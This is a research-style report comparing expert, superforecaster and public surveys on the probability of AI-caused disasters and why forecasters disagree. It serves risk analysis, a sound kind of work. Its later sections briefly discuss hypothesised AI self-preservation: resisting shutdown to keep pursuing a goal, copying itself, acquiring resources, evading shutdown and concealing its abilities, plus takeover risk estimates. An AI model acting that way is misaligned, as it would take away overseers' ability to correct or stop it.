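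The absolute probabilities are also open to question. The panel consisted of AI risk specialists rather than people with a record of accurate forecasting, and those who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. If worry inflates the probabilities in both scenarios by the same factor, the proportional fall is more reliable than either probability. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, notes that most established risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. That comparison relies on the absolute probabilities being accurate.

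### Safeguards against an epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters a narrower question, about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people in 2028. The resulting study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, examines how large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, would change that risk.

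The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%. According to *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, the median rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to complete a difficult laboratory task. If two safeguards were also in place, it fell to 0.4%. One was for AI companies to protect their models against jailbreaks and keep the models' underlying files private. The other was for major economies to require suppliers of sensitive laboratory materials to screen customers and orders.

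The capability adds 1.25 − 0.3 = 0.95 percentage points to the risk, and the safeguards remove 1.25 − 0.4 = 0.85 points. The share of the added risk that they remove is:

0.85 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 89%

The total risk falls by 68%, from 1.25% to 0.4%. The 89% fall in the risk above 0.3% is more comparable to the Delphi figures, which count only harm from AI, because people could cause an epidemic without AI. However, the 0.3% already allows for some help from AI, because the experts forecast it for 2028 without assuming anything about AI's abilities.

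This is a much larger reduction than in the Delphi study, but these experts also assumed much more. They considered specific safeguards, one of them backed by law in the major economies, and only one type of disaster. Half of the package is a duty on other companies, so the 89% doesn't measure what AI developers could achieve alone.

Because the calculation compares medians, its result can differ from the reduction that a typical expert expects. Suppose three experts put a risk at 1%, 2% and 3%, and then at 1%, 0.5% and 3% once they assume a safeguard. The median halves, from 2% to 1%, even though two of the three experts think the safeguard does nothing. The 89% is therefore best read as a summary of the group's answers, not as the reduction that a typical expert expects.

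### A condition met five years early

The median expert also forecast that if AI matched a top team of specialists on a test of practical problem-solving in virology, the annual risk would be 1.5%, five times the baseline. The superforecasters' results were similar.

Most participants thought that AI would not reach this level until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute then worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to compare AI models with human teams. The institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model already matched the top team in April 2025. The median forecast was at least five years too late, and the condition was met within months of the survey. AI models could probably also perform strongly on long-form questions about biological risk, a second capability in the survey.

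By their own answers, the experts should then have raised their forecasts for 2028 from about 0.3% to about 1.5%, unless they distrusted the test result or had learned something else in the meantime. The capability's surprisingly early arrival was no reason to give a different forecast, because the question had told them to assume it would exist by the first quarter of 2026. However, a high test score doesn't necessarily mean useful help in a laboratory. After a later trial measured such help directly, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates for 2028, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

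The experts could understand laboratories well and still misjudge the speed of AI progress, so the missed date doesn't show that they were wrong about epidemics. But it does affect how to use their advice on safeguards. A government that trusted their dates might have planned to have supplier screening in place by 2030, years after the capability arrived.

### A belief about cause is not a measured effect

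The experts gave conditional forecasts, and two conditional forecasts can differ even if the precautions do nothing, so these results do not show that precautions would halve the risk.

Suppose that relations between the major powers over the next five years are equally likely to be calm or tense. In a calm world, developers adopt precautions with a probability of 80%, and a disaster has a probability of 5%. In a tense world, the corresponding figures are 20% and 20%. Suppose also that the precautions are useless, so a disaster is equally likely with or without them in each world. Anyone who learns that developers adopted precautions should infer that the world is probably calm:

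- With precautions: 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8%
- Without precautions: 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 20% = 17%

The forecast falls by more than half, about as much as the Delphi panel's forecast for competitive dynamics, even though forcing a developer to adopt the precautions would not change the risk. Statisticians distinguish P(disaster | precautions), the probability after learning that precautions exist, from P(disaster | do(precautions)), the probability after someone imposes them. Estimating what a policy would achieve requires the second probability.

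Conditional forecasts can also err in the opposite direction, making useful precautions look weak or even harmful. Governments often tighten rules after a frightening near miss, and in that case the existence of precautions is also a sign of danger.

The experts in both studies were probably trying to estimate the safeguards' effect, since the natural way to answer "what if companies added safeguards?" is to imagine the safeguards and ask what they would stop. But neither study told them to hold everything else fixed, and the expert who included slower AI progress among the mitigations clearly didn't. Holding everything else fixed is harder with broader scenarios. For example, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, the experts' forecasts in LEAP imply that the risk of a deadly AI catastrophe is five times as high with rapid AI progress as with slow progress, but a world with rapid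 progress may differ in many other ways.

These estimates would still be opinions even if every expert reasoned perfectly about cause, because neither study compared real developers that had the safeguards with similar ones that lacked them. Experiments can test some parts of the causal chain, such as whether a safeguard stops testers from obtaining dangerous help. The last step, whether that help would lead to a disaster, is mostly a matter of judgement.

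### Would fewer precautions raise the risk as much?

Both studies are about adding precautions. Cutting corners often means dropping existing ones, and "business as usual" in the Delphi study doesn't cover that because it assumes that existing practices continue.

Those practices have since changed. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that in July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, judged that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development near specified danger thresholds. An expert who assumed in autumn 2025 that those commitments would last was therefore assuming somewhat more caution than the companies now promise.

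The Delphi figures can't correct for this on their own, because they estimate the effect of adding precautions, not of removing existing ones. If added precautions would lower a risk from 17% to 9%, removing the existing ones might raise it to 20% or to 60%. The first precautions a company takes may prevent the most obvious failures, in which case removing them would raise the risk by more than adding new ones would lower it. Or the existing precautions may do little, in which case removing them would hardly change the risk.

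Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, describes five levels of effort to prevent misaligned AI, and estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7% with the most effort and 75% with almost none. These are one person's estimates, not survey results. Here too, the effort itself may not explain the whole difference, because governments and companies in a world willing to make the most effort would probably be more careful in other ways as well.

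*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* similarly calculates that if companies follow a common rule instead of racing, the probability of catastrophe falls from an assumed 75% to 5.8%, or from 25% to 3.8% in a milder version. Because the starting figures are assumptions, the calculation is not independent evidence of how large the danger is.

Nobody seems to have surveyed experts directly on how much corner-cutting would raise the probability of a disaster. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites one of the closest surveys, in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have "more" or "much more" priority. When the examples of safety research included biased AI, the combined share stayed the same but fewer chose "much more". This is evidence of what the experts want, and perhaps of which harms worry them most, but someone could want more safety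 research while thinking current shortcuts add little risk.

The written comments in the Delphi study come closer to answering this question. One expert compared AI with the car and chemical industries, and predicted that companies would release models even when their own staff expected serious harm. Another revised their scores for competitive dynamics after reading other people's comments and deciding that corner-cutting and pressure to deploy could lead to quite severe disasters. Neither comment separates the effect of skipping a precaution from other causes. The 16.6% figure for competitive dynamics doesn't either, because it combines corner-cutting with everything else a race might change, including tension between states.

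A direct question would specify the precaution and the harm. For example, researchers could ask experts for the probability of an AI-caused disaster with at least 50 deaths by the end of 2030, first if the leading developers carry out every safety test in their current policies and then if they skip half of them. Researchers could also tell experts to imagine that a coin toss decides which tests go ahead, so that experts don't treat skipped tests as a sign of careless developers or more intense competition. Any difference between an expert's two answers would then reflect how much the expert thinks the tests themselves reduce the risk.

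## How likely do experts think major AI disasters are in the coming decades?

Several groups have forecast AI disasters without assuming that tests are skipped. The fullest set of answers comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's ninth LEAP survey, conducted in May and June 2026, which asked about both a serious accident and a disaster that kills more than a tenth of humanity. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports forecasts of outcomes as bad as extinction from 2,778 AI researchers surveyed in October 2023. The most pessimistic forecasts come from 59 leaders in AI safety and existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster), who answered a survey before a conference in February 2026.

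| Event | By when | Who answered | Median probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage | End of 2050 | LEAP experts (339 in its early surveys) | 62% |
| The same | End of 2050 | LEAP superforecasters (60 in its early surveys) | 70% |
| The same | End of 2050 | LEAP's public sample (about 1,400 in its early surveys) | 35% |
| An AI catastrophe kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2030 | LEAP experts | 0.3% |
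| The same | 2050 | LEAP experts | 2% |
| The same | 2100 | LEAP experts | 5% |
| Advanced AI leads to human extinction or a similarly bad outcome | 100 years in one version, no date in the others | 2,778 AI researchers, divided among versions | 5% (10% in one version) |
| Human extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | 2100 | 59 leaders in AI safety and existential risk | 25% |

The probabilities fall steeply as the death toll rises, then climb again at the bottom of the table, where different people answered different questions.

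### A serious accident by 2050

The first event in the table has a fairly low threshold for a period of more than 24 years, since a single airliner crash can kill over 50 people. Superforecasters thought it slightly more likely than the experts did, which is unusual. In the 2022 XPT, by contrast, the median superforecaster put AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 0.38% and AI experts put it at 3%, according to Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* Distrust of dramatic stories could explain both results, since a forecaster who doubts that AI will end humanity may still see many ordinary ways that 50 people could be killed.

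The public was the only group whose median was below 50%. People who don't forecast professionally may have pictured a more dramatic event than the threshold requires.

LEAP's respondents also forecast the date, on the assumption that such an event happens. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 25% chance that it would come by 2031 and a 50% chance that it would come by 2035. It would be easy to misquote this as a 50% chance of a disaster by 2035. To drop the assumption, one has to multiply by the probability that the event happens at all. For the experts, this gives:

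- By 2031: 62% × 25% ≈ 16%
- By 2035: 62% × 50% = 31%
- By 2050: 62%

These figures are approximate, because the product of two medians may not match the median expert's forecast. Even so, the 16% looks low beside the Delphi study, in which experts gave most of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, although the death threshold for a catastrophe was much higher.

A constant risk of about 4% a year would produce almost exactly the same three figures. This is a little odd, because AI will probably run far more of the world's infrastructure in 2045 than in 2028. For the yearly risk to stay flat, each use of AI would have to become safer about as fast as use grows. The experts may expect this, since something similar happened in commercial aviation. Or they may have had no strong view about timing and spread the probability evenly over the years.

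The forecasters most often expected such an event to come from a cyberattack or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Military systems that are autonomous or use AI came next. A lower tier included transport accidents, such as Wooldridge's example of a faulty update for self-driving cars, and people's deliberate use of AI as a weapon.

Not all of these would be safety failures. An error in a power grid's control software usually would be, although the fault might lie with the utility that installed the software rather than the company that built the model. But an autonomous weapon that kills 50 enemy soldiers may have done what its makers intended. The probability of a safety failure on this scale is therefore probably somewhat below 62%, and the probability of one caused by cutting corners is lower still.

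### The deaths of a tenth of humanity

LEAP's experts forecast how likely the larger catastrophe is under different assumptions about AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at intellectual and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the overall medians, which assume neither scenario.

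| AI catastrophe by | Slow progress | No assumption | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress multiplies the risk by about twelve in the period to 2030, and by five in the periods to 2050 and 2100. The average expert in an early LEAP survey gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance. At that probability, it would account for 0.23 × 1% = 0.23 percentage points of the 0.3% overall risk by 2030, or about three-quarters. Its share would be a little over half by 2050 and a little under half by 2100.

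This calculation is rough because it mixes averages with medians and uses scenario probabilities from 2025. But it shows how much the overall figures depend on the speed of AI progress. Anyone who now thinks rapid progress is the likeliest scenario should use figures closer to the right-hand column, which are two to three times the overall medians. (When the Forecasting Research Institute put a similar question to AI models in September 2026, their median for 2050 was 6%.)

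The experts also estimated the probability of a catastrophe of the same size from any cause, including war and disease. Their median estimates were 4.2% by 2050 and 10% by 2100, so AI accounts for roughly half the risk they see this century. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated AI's share of the risk for each respondent. The median share was about 30% under slow progress and 67% under rapid progress.

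Part of the disagreement about AI's share comes from definitions. Respondents who gave AI a large share argued that it was becoming so entangled with every other danger that a catastrophe without AI was hard to imagine. Those who gave it a smaller share thought the main dangers from other sources were substantial in their own right. If a terrorist group used a chatbot's advice to make a virus that killed a billion people, someone in the first camp would probably call this an AI catastrophe, while someone in the second might call it a biological attack by people who happened to use AI. They could give very different forecasts for AI even if they agreed on the probability of the attack.

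### Would smaller disasters come first?

Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that rapid progress raises the risk because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and prompt protective rules in time.

The median forecasts for 2050 are 62% for a serious AI accident and 2% for an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. Any such catastrophe would also count as a serious accident, so the forecasts imply that only about one in 30 futures with a serious accident also contains a catastrophe. However, the death threshold for the catastrophe is about 16 million times as high, so a thirtyfold drop in probability looks rather small. Many of the experts probably don't think of the catastrophe as a larger version of an ordinary accident.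 They may have a separate route in mind, such as an engineered pandemic or AI that escapes human control.

If so, the smaller disasters may prompt the wrong precautions. A blackout caused by faulty AI would probably lead to stricter rules for power companies, but it wouldn't give anyone much reason to screen orders for the ingredients of a virus. The smaller disasters might also come too late to serve as a warning. The experts' dates imply only about a 16% chance of a serious accident by 2031, whereas in the rapid scenario AI surpasses the best humans by 2030. Rapid progress would presumably bring accidents forward too, but the most capable systems could still arrive before the first serious accident.

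Governments sometimes act before anyone dies, which supports the optimists' argument. The US government's order to Anthropic in June 2026 came without any prior disaster. Smaller incidents, or tests that reveal a dangerous ability, could also serve as warnings, so the argument requires only some alarming event before the catastrophe, not necessarily one with 50 deaths. But it is much less certain how far governments would go after a minor incident than after a major one.

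### Slower harms, and benefits

Two other questions in LEAP's ninth survey concern harms that build up gradually. If AI progress is slow, the median expert expects Americans to report $46 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2031. If it is rapid, the forecast is $70 billion, with a one-in-four chance of at least $93 billion. Many respondents expected deepfakes and personalised messages to drive the increase by making fraud easier. Those with the highest forecasts thought AI helps attackers more than defenders.

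Yet even the experts' forecast of $70 billion would require growth to slow. Reported losses rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, or about 27% a year. At that rate they would reach about $87 billion in 2031. The forecast isn't alarmist, then, and the experts may be right to expect less than $87 billion, because growth rates like this rarely last.

The other question is how many of the world's ten largest economies will be authoritarian in 2040. The Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index now puts two in that category, China and Russia, and the median expert expects roughly the same number in 2040. But under rapid AI progress, the median expert gives about a 25% chance of at least four and a 5% chance of at least five. Respondents with higher forecasts argued that AI strengthens the tools of surveillance, censorship and repression. Under rapid progress, the panel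 therefore considers major political damage by 2040 about five times as likely as an AI catastrophe by 2050.

The panel that made these forecasts isn't hostile to AI, and it expects better health if AI progresses rapidly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* summarises the tenth survey, in which the median expert expected 500,000 deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 under rapid progress, compared with 1.65 million under slow progress. The median expert also expected US life expectancy in 2100 to be 95 under rapid progress and 85 under slow progress.

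Counting lives gives a partial comparison of these benefits with the risks. Rapid progress raises the median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050, meaning a disaster with at least 800 million deaths, from 1% to 5%. That increase of four percentage points amounts to at least 32 million expected deaths. Saving 1.15 million people a year from the three diseases would take about 28 years to offset 32 million deaths. The comparison leaves out the longer lives that everyone else might enjoy, as well as every benefit and harm that the panel didn't forecast.

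### What AI researchers expect

Unlike LEAP, the survey by Grace and colleagues included only AI researchers. They invited about 20,000 people, nearly everyone they could contact who had published in one of six leading AI conferences and journals in the previous year, and 15% responded. The preprint (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) and the October 2025 journal article report the same survey, so they are not independent pieces of evidence.

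Most of the risk questions concerned the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, or of advanced AI more generally. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, every participant received a question about extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. Nearly all also answered one of three versions of a second question, which asked about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% for three of these four questions and 10% for the other. Depending on the question, 38% to 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%.

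Overall, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from AI were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of these optimists, or about a third of all respondents, still gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely good outcome.

The result probably doesn't come from worried researchers being more willing to take part. AI Impacts points out that the invitation didn't mention risk, and that the median was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. But this also means that many of the answers came from people who had hardly considered the subject, and they may have meant little more by 5% than "unlikely, but not impossible".

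LEAP's experts also gave a median of 5%, for an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100, but the match is partly a coincidence. The researchers were asked about something much worse, mostly with no deadline, and their questions included outcomes in which nobody dies but people lose control of their future.

The researchers' answers are also three years old. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024, but the results don't seem to have appeared, and its FAQ still lists them as "coming soon". In a newer survey of AI researchers, published in late 2026, more than half of the respondents wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). This policy preference doesn't show how likely they think a disaster is, because a person could hold it at almost any probability of disaster.

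The same problem affects a survey of national security specialists by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 61% thought the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe was at or above their own limit for continuing to push for US leadership in AI. Someone with a limit of 1% and someone with a limit of 30% could both be in that majority.

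Researchers at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes that for most of them it is not existential risk. This is compatible with the survey by Grace and colleagues, which measured how likely researchers think an outcome is, not how much it worries them. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance may still worry more about misinformation, which is already a problem.

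### People who work on existential risk

The highest median for extinction or a similar outcome comes from the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field. In February 2026, its organisers asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. Nine people gave at least 70%.

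This group is far from a random sample. People who think the risk is negligible rarely make a career of reducing it, and are even less likely to be invited to such a meeting. One critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with a particular set of ideas, then asked them to read memos by some of the leading proponents of those ideas before polling them. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos, but accepted that the group leaned towards one outlook. The 25% is good evidence of what leading people in this field believe, but weak evidence of what a neutral expert would conclude after studying the same arguments.

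The question didn't require AI to be the cause, so a nuclear war or a natural pandemic could also count. Respondents also interpreted "disempowerment" differently. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment was quite likely, and not necessarily bad. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it.

Many attendees were also worried about people using AI to seize power, not only about AI turning against people. When the organisers asked where the field should put more effort, 43 of the 59 chose this danger, while the group leaned slightly against more work on takeover by misaligned AI. Some may have thought that misaligned AI already gets enough attention, so this doesn't show which danger they consider more likely. Still, some of the 25% probably reflects fear of a permanent dictatorship rather than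 rogue AI.

### Agreement on accidents, disagreement on extinction

Some individual experts also give the worst outcomes higher probabilities than LEAP's medians. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at over 10%. The median LEAP expert gave a 2% chance of a far smaller death toll over a period more than twice as long. Harford also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, who called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

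The experts and superforecasters in LEAP give similar probabilities for a serious AI accident by 2050, and most people in both groups think one is more likely than not. The public's figure is 35%, half that of the superforecasters. For extinction and similar outcomes, median estimates range from 0.38% among the XPT's superforecasters to 25% among the summit's attendees, which is about 66 times as high. Individual estimates vary even more.

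This contrast is partly arithmetic, because no forecast can be double 62%, whereas a forecast of 0.38% can double many times. Odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, have no such ceiling. The superforecasters' odds of a serious accident are about four times the public's, while the summit attendees' odds of extinction or disempowerment are nearly 90 times the XPT superforecasters' odds of AI-caused extinction. The broader wording of the summit's question explains some of that gap, but it would have to make the outcome dozens of times as likely to explain most of it. The forecasts from both of LEAP's specialist groups therefore give governments reason to prepare for a serious AI accident, though they come from only one survey. Estimates of extinction risk depend heavily on which group is asked.

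## Why do informed forecasters disagree so widely?

Two projects that had forecasters answer each other's arguments did not close the gap between experts and superforecasters on extinction, so a lack of such debate is probably not the full explanation. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the first, the XPT, for four months in 2022, and a smaller one in 2023 for people who disagreed especially strongly.

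### Four months of argument

The XPT had 169 participants, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. They made forecasts first alone, then in teams from their own group, and then in teams that mixed the two groups. In the fourth stage, each team read other teams' forecasts and could revise its own.

The organisers could not pay anyone for correctly predicting extinction, so they rewarded accurate forecasts of nearer events, explanations that persuaded other participants, and accurate guesses about other participants' forecasts.

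Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give these median forecasts:

| Outcome by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe (over 10% of humanity dies within five years) | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI-caused extinction (fewer than 5,000 people survive) | 3% | 0.38% |

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views. Different expectations about the speed of AI progress explain only a little of the disagreement. The two groups barely differed on three questions about AI test scores in 2030, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. When the organisers told superforecasters to assume that AGI would exist by 2070, their median probability of extinction rose only from 0.38% to 1%.

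Some participants in the XPT blamed its format. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, thought that 59 questions spread the debate too thinly. Another recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the subject by the time it came. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The XPT was therefore a fairly weak test of whether better arguments could change people's minds.

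### Eight weeks on one question

The 2023 project was an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. It had 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, who had all put the probability of AI-caused extinction below 1% in the XPT. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

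The sceptics and the concerned group debated whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below one million, or its annual output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. The sceptics' median forecast moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them said this was because of how policymakers and the public had responded to OpenAI's GPT-4, not because of the sceptics' arguments.

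The two sides understood each other's arguments and could summarise them well in video calls and a closing survey. They also proposed about 250 "cruxes", or questions about the near future whose answers might change their forecasts for 2100, and tested the most promising ones.

The crux that did most to reduce disagreement was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would report a set of dangerous abilities by the end of 2030. Leading models would have to be able to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory. Rosenberg and colleagues work through the effect on a typical pair, a sceptic at 0.2% and a concerned participant at 22.9%:

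- If evaluators find these abilities, the pair move to 0.22% and 30.5%, a gap of 30.3 percentage points.
- If they don't, the pair move to 0.20% and 19.4%, a gap of 19.2 points.

Combining the pair's own forecasts gives a 22% chance that evaluators find the abilities. The expected gap is then:

0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 percentage points

This is about 5% smaller than the original 22.7 points. The narrowing comes entirely from the case where evaluators find nothing and the concerned participant becomes slightly less worried.

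A typical sceptic couldn't have expected the answer to any single question to change their forecast much more. Someone who starts at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ending up above 1%, because the average of their possible later forecasts would then exceed 0.1%. Several alarming findings together might have a larger effect, but the study didn't cover combinations.

For both concerned and sceptical forecasters, the most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If three of five named AI safety researchers halved their estimates, the median forecast among the concerned would fall to 6%, while the median among the sceptics would not change.

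The groups came much closer on a longer timescale. The organisers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human wellbeing:

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Whole period, asked as one question | 40% | 30% |

The columns don't add up exactly because each figure is a separate median. Much of the disagreement is about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. But agreement about the next thousand years is weak evidence that either group is right, since nobody has a track record of forecasting over such periods.

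### Tools or agents?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examines the beliefs behind experts' views of AI risk. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 responded. Their answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn them off, and that warnings of catastrophe were overstated. People who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control.

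The two clusters are tendencies, and their views overlap. Among all respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks were generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

Many of the experts surveyed had little knowledge of basic safety concepts. One is "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to adopt the same subgoals, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. About 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. The figure was 58% for "scalable oversight", or methods of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, and 33% for the AI alignment problem.

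Field suggests that unfamiliarity may explain more of the scepticism than real disagreement does, but the evidence is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the view that risks are overstated was only 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. People who already worry about AI may also be more likely to read about its dangers. When Field gave respondents short passages to read, their views hardly changed. The sceptics in the 2023 project had spent far longer on the arguments, and their views hardly changed either.

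### The arguments and the replies

Sceptics usually start from past technologies, which tended to change the world more slowly than enthusiasts predicted. Concerned forecasters prefer a comparison with species, because the arrival of humans led to the extinction of large mammals on most continents. That comparison is weak in one respect, since people design AI but those mammals had no part in designing humans. Past technologies are an imperfect guide too. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform human thinking in over 95% of economically relevant fields, which no earlier technology has done. Sceptics reply that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that businesses would take time to adopt both, though these are better reasons to expect a later disaster than to expect none.

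The sharpest disagreement is about whether AI would pursue goals of its own. Suppose an AI system's job is to run a factory. It can't do that if someone turns it off, so it has a reason to resist, even if nobody gave it a survival instinct. Concerned forecasters add that such a system could kill people as a side effect of pursuing its goal. Sceptics answer that this theory has little evidence behind it, and that AI may remain a tool or stay under the control of people and other AI systems. The factory example shows why resistance is possible, but not how often training would produce a system that pursued its goal so single-mindedly.

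The concerned and the sceptics disagreed much more about extinction that an AI system causes intentionally than about extinction through human misuse of AI. For the first, by 2100, their median forecasts were 12% and 0.02%, a ratio of 600. For the second, they were 0.5% and 0.03%, a ratio of about 17.

Like the optimists on LEAP's panel, sceptics expect warning signs to come early enough for people to respond. Early warnings are most useful against dangers that grow gradually, and much less useful against an AI system that conceals its abilities. Concerned forecasters point to the race between developers, yet they expected more regulation than the sceptics did. Their median member gave an 80% chance that the US government would require testing of AI systems before deployment by 2030, compared with 10% for the median sceptic. These forecasts were made in ten minutes or less, but they suggest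 that the groups disagree less about whether governments will act than about whether their action will be enough. Learning that the US had such a rule wouldn't have changed either group's median forecast of catastrophe.

One of the sceptics' better arguments is that killing nearly everyone is much harder than killing a great many people, since some would survive in remote places. This explains only part of the gap between the two groups' forecasts. For an AI disaster that kills over 60% of humanity within five years, the concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%, a ratio of 32. For an existential catastrophe, the ratio was about 170. The difficulty of killing the survivors therefore accounts for a factor of about five, and other disagreements account for the remaining factor of 32.

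Survival may also be the wrong test. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project thought its definition covered only about a quarter of the AI takeovers they feared, because it left out those that many people would survive. Some disputes about AI risk are partly about definitions. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on debates about AI on a popular podcast, separates definitional premises from factual, causal and moral ones.

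Each side thinks the other has more to prove. Sceptics say that extinction requires many unlikely things to go wrong, while concerned forecasters say that survival requires many things to go right. Modest differences in the probability of each step can produce a very large difference in the final probability. If a catastrophe requires five things to happen, and each has a 25% chance once the previous ones have happened, its probability is about 0.1%. At 75% per step, it is about 24%. These figures are close to the starting medians of the sceptics and the concerned forecasters, respectively.

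Another commenter argued that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, so an argument that fails to persuade careful forecasters is probably weak. A participant in the project replied that the superforecasters had earned their records on geopolitical questions that resolved within months, and that several concerned participants had records at least as good. The organisers had also chosen the sceptics for their scepticism. The burden of proof may matter less for policy than it seems, since one sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

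### Bias, starting assumptions or weak evidence?

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* summarises a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann that fully rational people can't disagree if they start with the same probabilities and have common knowledge of one another's rationality and current probabilities. Lasting disagreement therefore means that at least one of these conditions isn't met. Real forecasters may fail any of them, but different starting probabilities alone are enough to sustain disagreement.

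Suppose a sceptic who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and a concerned forecaster who puts it at 25% see new evidence, and both judge it three times as likely to appear if a catastrophe is coming than if one isn't. Each should triple their odds, which moves the sceptic to about 0.3% and the concerned forecaster to 50%. Both have updated correctly and in the same direction, but the gap in percentage points has doubled. To bring the sceptic up to 25%, the evidence would have to be over 300 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming, so it isn't surprising that nobody produced anything that strong in a few months of debate.

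The XPT contains some evidence that participants' starting assumptions weren't only about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that participants with higher forecasts for AI risk also tended to have higher forecasts for nuclear and biological risks. Unlike an argument about instrumental convergence, a general belief that the world is fragile might explain this pattern.

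Karger and colleagues place more weight on bias. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when the outcome is too distant to embarrass them. In the XPT, strong proponents of AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts about the long term but not the short term. This pattern fits the bias explanation, but it would also fit an honest belief that the danger lies decades away. The same proponents also overestimated how high other participants' long-range forecasts of AI risk would be, an error that is harder to defend.

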